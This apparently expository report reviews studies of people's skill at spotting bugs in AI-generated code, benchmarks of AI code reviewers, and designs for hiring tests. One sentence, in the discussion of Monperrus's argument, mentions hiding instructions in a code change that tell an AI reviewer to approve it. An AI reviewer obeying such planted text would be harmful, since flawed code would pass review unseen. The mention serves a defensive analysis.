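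A third experiment followed students for two days. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 undergraduates three short exercises in C to do using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
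| Same quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the exercises | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

The two groups forgot at about the same rate, but the ChatGPT group had learned less, perhaps because they spent a third less time on the exercises. A student who uses the time saved to study might learn just as much.

The quiz tested memory more than judgment. One question asked students to write out a line from their own solution. Right after the session, 85% of the search group did so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Reviewers don't need to remember code word for word, because it is in front of them. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI help improved coding without significantly affecting what people retained, either immediately or a week later.

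The kind of help people get may matter more than whether they get any. In *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, Pankiewicz and Baker (2024) gave some students in a programming course GPT-4 hints whenever their code failed to compile, but only for the first half of the problems in each module. On the later problems, without hints, these students outperformed a group that had never had hints on five of the six most common types of error. The lowest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had also used AI to deal with errors. One difference is that students who get a hint about a compiler error still have to fix the code themselves. Compiler errors are also the easiest kind to notice, because the computer reports them.

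### Years of practice on Codeforces

Hour-long experiments can't show what happens over a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses eight years of records covering 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter contests that determine their rating.

Yao distinguishes people who use a model instead of practicing from people who use it while practicing, for instance by asking for hints and then solving the problem themselves. Both groups can submit the same correct solution, and the website doesn't record who used AI. Yao therefore relied on indirect signs of AI use during practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure.

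To separate the two kinds of user, Yao looked at who had reached two elite competitions, one for university teams and one for school pupils. Both competitions and their qualifying rounds forbid AI. People who had let AI do their practice would probably fail to qualify, so most qualifiers should have kept practising seriously.

Among users who hadn't reached either competition, an increase of one standard deviation in the sign of AI use was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300 across all users. There was no clear relationship among users who had reached one. Among university contestants who started competing after GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher, by about 0.16 problems on an average of 4.8.

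These results fit the idea that AI slows people who use it to avoid practice and may help those who don't, but they are fragile. Yao found no abrupt change in how people practised when ChatGPT came out. Newer users' advantage in first-attempt successes was absent on the easiest problems and largest on fairly hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if a model were supplying the answers. The positive result for contestants lost statistical significance when Yao included less active users. Contest programmers also write solutions from scratch, so even a firm result would only concern a skill related to finding errors in AI-generated code.

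A school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised by Yao, provides better causal evidence that the form of help matters. Ordinary access to ChatGPT raised pupils' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on later exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions also raised practice grades, without the drop in exam grades.

### Losing a skill already learned

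The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from doctors looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After several clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the rate at which experienced doctors detected adenomas in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The task is reasonably comparable to code review because the doctor has to notice something that is usually absent.

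*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

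For software engineers, the same paper found only industry usage data and self-reports. In a more recent survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), engineers said that with AI they broke problems into parts less and made less use of the debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that they can inspect it. They may be losing practice, but someone who uses a debugger less often can still be good at using it.

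At least one result suggests that using AI can build skill. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, after using an AI assistant, handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Call-centre workers can learn from reading the assistant's suggestions, and engineers who read a model's code closely may learn from it too.

### Teaching with planted bugs

If people learn to debug by encountering errors, teachers can give them errors on purpose. *BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024) describes a tool that does this for beginners learning C. A language model writes faulty versions of a function and a program tests them, as in the later classroom lab at Auckland. BugSpotter also has the model correct each faulty version, and the correction must pass every test.

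Students don't repair the code. They have to supply an input on which it fails, the wrong output it gives and the right output. In one exercise, a function should add up the positive numbers in a list, but contains this line:

```
if (values[i] < 0)
```

The comparison sign is the wrong way round, so the function adds up the negative numbers instead of the positive ones. A student could answer with the list 1, −2, 3, for which the function returns −2 when it should return 4. To answer correctly, the student has to understand both the description and what the faulty code does.

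This trains reviewers to look for counterexamples before they suspect an error, a habit they often lack. In the think-aloud study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers mostly looked for a counterexample only after they had become suspicious.

BugSpotter also avoids a common problem with answer keys, which is that they can miss bugs, because it marks an answer by running the code. In one exercise, a function is meant to calculate average rainfall, and the researchers describe its bug as a failure to check that there are any valid readings before dividing by their number. But the function also divides one whole number by another, so C drops the fraction, and readings of 1 and 2 give an average of 1.00 instead of 1.50. A student who submitted those readings should get full credit, even though the description doesn't mention this second bug.

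In a trial at the University of Auckland, 741 students attempted the exercises. Success rates on the three problems were 67%, 41% and 39%. They did not differ significantly between bugs generated by a model and bugs written by an instructor, so teachers can save some work by having a model generate them. The evaluation didn't test whether students were better at finding bugs afterwards.

HypoCompass, another teaching tool, reverses the usual roles. In Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023), *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, the student plays a teaching assistant and a language model plays a series of beginners who need help:

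1. The student writes a set of test cases for a problem.
2. A simulated beginner turns up with a faulty program.
3. The student picks or writes a test case that exposes the fault and chooses an explanation from several candidates. The wrong candidates describe bugs that fail similar tests, so the student can't rule them out at a glance.
4. If the explanation is right, the model makes that one correction. If it is wrong, the model says it is confused and points to what the code really does.

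In HypoCompass, the model repairs the code, so the student spends the time working out what caused the bugs. To measure learning, Ma and colleagues gave 19 novices a test, had them use HypoCompass on two problems, and then gave them another test, all within about an hour. Their scores rose by 11.7%, and they finished the second test 13.6% faster. People wrote the bugs in both tests, and none of those bugs had appeared in the practice.

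Ma and colleagues conclude that students could learn debugging skills that transfer to real bugs. The experiment can't establish this because it had no control group. People often do better the second time they take a similar test, and these students had also spent part of the hour on a problem from the first test. A later paper, *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), mistakenly describes the improvement as relative to "controls".

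### Does practice help people find new errors?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether practice on flawed AI-generated code makes people better at detecting new errors later. HypoCompass is the closest, but its students knew every program was faulty, and the model wrote the bugs to imitate beginners' mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues, who ran the later Auckland lab, say the learning benefits of such labs still need testing, with tests before and after, delayed follow-ups and new tasks.

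Some evidence suggests that training and practice can help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing which of their first solutions had failed, although they may just have been getting used to the format. Intelligence analysts became better at telling AI-generated images from real ones after a course. But in Becker and colleagues' visual search experiments, the benefit of practice was mostly limited to the kinds of target people had practised on.

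A convincing study would randomly assign people either to practise judging AI-generated code, with feedback, or to spend the same time on ordinary programming exercises. Without that control group, any improvement could come from the extra hours of programming.

Unlike the Auckland lab, the practice would need to include plenty of correct code, or people might just learn to flag code more often. To check for that, the researchers would have to report sensitivity (how well people tell flawed code from correct code) separately from response bias (how readily they call code flawed).

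The final test should use programs that participants haven't seen. Some should contain the kinds of error they practised on, and others should contain different kinds, including real mistakes that a current model made and a project's tests didn't catch. Participants would take the test weeks after practising, without AI and without knowing how many items were flawed. Later, the researchers could give everyone a building task with an agent whose code contained a silent defect, without mentioning the defect. This would show whether people check code without being told to, which a reviewing exercise can't show.

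Such a study would have to be fairly large. If the test measured the skill perfectly, about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. Short tests on flawed code are much noisier than that. With a reliability of 0.4, the visible improvement would shrink to

0.5 × √0.4 ≈ 0.32

standard deviations, and each group would need nearly 160 people. HypoCompass had 19 in total. A single run of the Auckland course, which produced usable records from 917 students, would be large enough even if half of them skipped the final test.

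## What should engineers be tested on if AI reviewers find more bugs?

Hiring or training people to find bugs makes less sense if a model can do it better. In 2024, OpenAI's models caught more planted bugs than its paid human reviewers did, and models have improved a great deal since. If a model can find such a bug for a few dollars, an employer gains little from an engineer who can find it too. A candidate who takes the test at home can also paste the code into a model and submit its answer.

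The objection is right for simple planted bugs. Zietsman (2026) had Claude review five short Python functions five times each. Each function had one textbook bug, such as a leap-year rule that got century years wrong, and Claude found the bug in all 25 reviews. A test made of such bugs no longer shows that candidates can find anything a model would miss, but it can still show whether they can read code, which they need to do before they can judge a model's review of it.

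### The case against human code review

In *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer at all. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of how the code is changing.
2. AI agents can now do all of this at least as well as people, and more cheaply.
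3. When an agent writes the code, human approval gives little assurance. People can't see subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass.
4. Human review also can't keep up, because agents produce more code without adding reviewers.
5. A separate agent should therefore review the code, and people should step in only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky.

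Steps 3 and 4 have good support. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of the defects that had passed an agent's checks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an engineer whose weekly code went from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, which is more than anyone reads carefully in a week.

People are still reviewing code, though. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at agents' pull requests on GitHub that had been merged into the codebase. The share that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for people's own pull requests. These figures don't measure how careful the reviews were. In 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it.

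Step 2 is weaker. Monperrus ran no new experiment and relies partly on benchmarks that test agents on fixing problems rather than reviewing code. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in one such benchmark. The studies Monperrus cites on the quality of AI reviews date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models in either direction. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but more recent studies found that a thorough review takes several minutes and that a model reviewing the same file twice often finds different errors.

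Monperrus takes several objections seriously. An AI reviewer may miss defects unlike anything in its training data, so Monperrus suggests requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to review a change and agree on it. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and for security flaws the paper suggests using models that specialise in security. Someone could also hide instructions in a change telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem. Teams would also lose some of the informal conversation through which engineers learn from each other, so the paper recommends pair programming and mentoring.

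Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person is legally accountable. People would also handle changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That last exception could cover a lot of ordinary work, since Yuan and colleagues found that many of a model's errors arise because the instructions left something open.

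### What AI reviewers catch and miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, is the most thorough test of recent AI reviewers. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. To see whether software is ready for this, the researchers searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, which gave them 1,000 review tasks with real bugs instead of planted ones.

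An AI agent then reviewed each pull request. It could explore the rest of the project, and nobody told it that there was a bug. The researchers counted a review as a success if one of the agent's top five comments described the known bug.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the best result today is probably higher.

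Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% is little evidence of human skill, because the researchers took half of the bugs from human review comments and the other half from problems that surfaced after the change had been merged. They got 82.1% by adding the half that people caught to the agent's catches in the other half, of which it found 64.2%. They did not observe people and agents working together. The agent also missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

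The benchmark also has no false-alarm rate, because every pull request contained a known bug. The best agent made about six comments per review, and the researchers didn't check how many of the comments unrelated to the known bug were right.

Agents performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 more tasks that Yang and colleagues built from two very large private company codebases. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the company code. To find the rest, a reviewer had to look at other files, know something about the project or run the program. The difference in visibility explained only about a fifth of the drop in performance.

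When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Six leading models opened that file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and described the bug correctly in 56.2%. Sometimes they trusted what the code's author had written. In a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, the author described what a condition was meant to do in both a code comment and the pull request description. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In another project, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

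Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching code that would be hard to maintain and worse at catching severe bugs. Interviews with planted errors usually focus on severe bugs, where people add the least.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small test of combining different models, as Monperrus suggested. Song used 30 texts in Korean that Claude Opus 4.6 had written: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

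The advantage may have little to do with mixing models. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews combined, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 56.7% was also the best result from several runs, and mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors in others. A program matched comments to errors, mostly by line numbers and keywords, so all these figures are approximate. Newer models have replaced both reviewers.

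Song's results by type of error are more useful for designing a test. Four AI reviewers found 35% to 58% of the factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the omissions. Three of the four could compare the text with the original request. Missing functionality is hard to spot because there is no faulty line to look at.

### Rules that the code doesn't mention

After Claude had found every textbook bug, Zietsman tried five functions that each broke an industry-specific rule. In the first attempt, each function's description included the rule, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman then removed the rules from the descriptions and ran the reviews again.

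Claude still found three of the bugs every time, partly because the code contained clues such as a suspicious fixed number. It found a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known points. The function drew a straight line between them, but bond markets conventionally use a formula based on logarithms. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the function correct.

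In another experiment, four AI reviewers each reviewed five new functions, five times per function. The table shows how many reviews found the bug.

| What the broken rule was about | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a "gas day" begins in the energy trade | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
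| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the aviation example, the rule requires 30 minutes of reserve fuel for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the code swapped them. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule in all five reviews. Someone who relied on those reviews would have been more confident in the faulty code than before.

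These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the rules because they seemed likely to cause trouble. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well have learned all ten rules, since all ten are public. But many companies have rules that nobody has published, or even written down, and a more capable model can't recall a rule it was never given.

Zietsman also wrote automatic tests that stated each rule, and these caught every bug. They were bound to, because Zietsman already knew the bugs. Still, the result shows that people can help most by knowing the rules, since a computer can check a rule once somebody has turned it into a test.

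### When people start from an AI's review

Many teams don't choose between a human and an AI reviewer. The AI comments first, and a person then decides what to do. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this arrangement on 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

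- They reviewed the program from scratch.
- They started from a review by GPT-4, which is now long out of date.
- They started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it but presented it as the work of an AI.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. Their final reviews averaged 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems, which two outside developers had rated as more serious.

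That is a disappointing result for reviewers who had help. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had also found half of the remaining 58%, as they might have working alone, the total would have been about 71%. This estimate is rough, because people and models tend to find the same easy problems. Still, the developers seem to have added very little of their own. They mostly commented on code that GPT-4 had already pointed to. GPT-4 missed, for example, a function that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but converted them to base 8.

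The AI reviews didn't save time either. Even developers who received the complete list took about as long as those who started without one. The researchers attribute this to the work of understanding and checking each comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

Outside the laboratory, people seem much less willing to follow an AI reviewer. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 60% to 70% of models' review comments remained unresolved. Many of the ignored comments were probably trivial or wrong, but some may have been right, and the adoption rate alone doesn't measure how well engineers tell them apart.

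### What is left to test in people

Employers should test how many bugs an engineer catches that the AI misses, not just compare the engineer's hit rate with the AI's. If an AI reviewer finds 72 out of 100 bugs, an engineer who finds 50, all of them among those 72, adds nothing. An engineer who finds only 20, including 14 that the AI missed, would score far lower on an ordinary bug hunt but would halve the number of bugs that get through, from 28 to 14.

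A test-maker can therefore run a good AI reviewer on possible test items and keep mostly those it gets wrong. OpenAI's contractors did something similar when they looked for bugs that their AI critic missed. The employer would have to repeat this whenever a much better model appeared.

The studies above suggest several abilities that such a test could measure. One is knowing what the code is for, which is difficult to test fairly. If the instructions state the rule that the code breaks, a model can find the error by comparing the two, as Claude did in Zietsman's first attempt. If the rule isn't stated, the test favours candidates who have worked in that industry, because outsiders have no way of knowing it. The interviewer can avoid both problems by revealing the rule only when a candidate asks a relevant question.

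Asking well means knowing which questions need a person. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes a team at the business software company Salesforce whose agents were asking engineers about nearly everything. Most of the questions were what Pandey calls lookups, such as whether a component already existed, which the agents could answer by searching the code. The rest required judgment. For example, when the agents were building a control for removing the link between a field and its data, one question was whether removing the link should clear the whole field or keep any fixed text in it. The code couldn't settle this, because the answer depended on what the team wanted users to experience.

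Spotting a missing requirement is closely related, and Song's results suggest AI reviewers are poor at it. A candidate has to consider who will use the program and what happens to each of them.

Engineers who can't read everything also have to choose what to check. Yang and colleagues found that agents missed more bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in changes that were themselves bug fixes. An interviewer could show a candidate ten changes that an AI reviewer had approved, three of them flawed, and allow time to read only four. Part of the score would be the number of flawed changes the candidate opened. With only three flawed changes, luck would affect this number a lot, so the exercise works better as a basis for discussion than as a precise measure.

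Engineers now routinely have to judge an AI reviewer's claims, and the AI's severity labels are of limited help. In Song's experiment, AI reviewers from a different company than the code's author marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. Research on AI reviewers can involve this kind of judgment too. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used AI agents to label 90 code changes according to written rules. The researchers then checked the labels, and the first author ruled on every proposed correction.

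Finally, somebody has to decide when to refuse a change, which isn't the same as finding a bug. An engineer might reasonably reject a working change because it is too large for anyone to understand. Some of the engineers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected would require human approval only for changes that could do serious damage. A test could ask candidates whether they would approve the same change in two settings, one risky and one not. Someone who gives the same answer for the same reasons both times probably hasn't considered the harm a mistake could do.

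### An item on a missing requirement

Suppose a gym wants to let members pause their membership. The candidate receives this request: "Members can pause for one to three months at a time. They pay nothing and can't enter the gym while paused." An agent has written code that stops the monthly charge, blocks the member's entry card, and reverses both at the end of the pause. The tests pass, and an AI reviewer has approved the code.

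The request doesn't mention members who have already paid for a year. They have no monthly charge to stop, so a member who pauses from March to May loses three paid months unless the gym extends the membership. The candidate should ask whether it does. The interviewer, playing the gym's manager, answers yes from a prepared sheet. The candidate then has to suggest a test, such as checking that a three-month pause extends a January-to-December membership to the end of March.

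The interviewer could score the question, the explanation of who loses out, and the test separately. A candidate who asks twenty questions will probably ask the right one by chance, so a limit of three is sensible.

Other candidates could get the same code with one more sentence in the request: "Annual memberships still end on their original date." That sentence makes the change correct, even if the policy seems harsh, so a candidate who rejects it as a bug raises a false alarm. To measure false alarms properly, each candidate would need several such items, some with the gap and some without.

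A good AI reviewer might also notice the gap, so the employer should check whether it does. If so, the employer should include the reviewer's question in the material and score what the candidate does next, since only the gym can answer the question.

### An item on an AI reviewer's claims

The next item needs only a few lines of code. A shop's website shows the average rating of each product, which a function computes from a list. The list contains ratings from 0 to 5, and `None` for customers who bought the product but didn't rate it. The site calls the function only for products that at least one customer has rated.

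```
def average_rating(ratings):
    scores = [r for r in ratings if r]
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The candidate also gets three comments from an AI reviewer:

1. Critical: the function crashes if the list contains `None`.
2. Major: the function crashes if nobody has rated the product.
3. Minor: the function ignores ratings of 0.

The first comment is false because the condition `if r` removes every `None` before the function adds anything up. The second is true of the function by itself, but the site never calls it in that situation. The third is right and matters most. Python treats 0 as false, so `if r` also removes ratings of 0. For the list [0, 4, `None`], the function returns 4 when the average should be 2, which makes bad products look better than they are.

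A strong candidate may notice that if a product's only rating is 0, the function removes it, divides by zero and crashes. None of the comments mention this case. The second comment described a real crash but gave the wrong cause. Changing the condition to `if r is not None` fixes both problems.

The severity labels are deliberately misleading, so a candidate who trusts them will start with the false alarm. For each comment, the candidate should say whether to act on it and give a list of ratings that supports the decision. With enough correct and incorrect comments, the interviewer could calculate d′, counting a false comment as the flawed item. A current model could easily solve this example, so the candidate would have to work without one, or the employer would need a harder version.

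### Should candidates have AI during the test?

Tristan Hume, who leads a team at Anthropic that makes programs run faster, has faced this question repeatedly. His *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test that allowed AI and that more than 1,000 candidates completed. By May 2025, over half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best human score within the two-hour limit, and the person who set that score had also used Claude.

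Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI from the test. He refused, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still do important work alongside AI, so a test should let them show it. A ban also gives an advantage to candidates who break it, and it tests engineers in conditions they will seldom face, since they will have a model at work.

If candidates can use AI during the test, their scores may reflect the model's ability rather than their own. Other colleagues suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone, but Hume worried that people would spend half their time understanding the problem while Claude moved ahead, and that the best strategy might be to sit back and watch. When students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment used an agent, their finished pages no longer showed who understood the code. An employer who wants to know whether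 someone would notice a model's mistake has to see them reason without the model's help at some point.

Hume's solution was a set of puzzles in an unusual, very restricted programming language, which Claude handled badly. Early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work. But he regrets that the new test no longer resembles the job, and nothing in his account suggests that it measures how well people check a model's code. He says his engineers now spend their time on tasks such as difficult debugging and working out how to verify that systems are correct, which are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

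Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, gave up on coding interviews in October 2026. In *Hunger beats tenure*, he writes that Claude is now better than people at small coding challenges and that his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how they do on them. He offers no figures. His complaint is about writing code, and it also applies to simple bug hunts, but it doesn't obviously apply to the two items above.

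Pocus let candidates ask a model about anything except the bug itself. A better compromise is to split the test in two. Candidates first review the code without AI and hand in their notes. Then they all receive the same AI review and can revise their verdicts. The first part shows what they can find alone, before the AI's comments narrow their attention, as happened in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. The second shows whether they accept the AI's correct findings, reject its false ones, and stand by a correct objection that the AI didn't raise.
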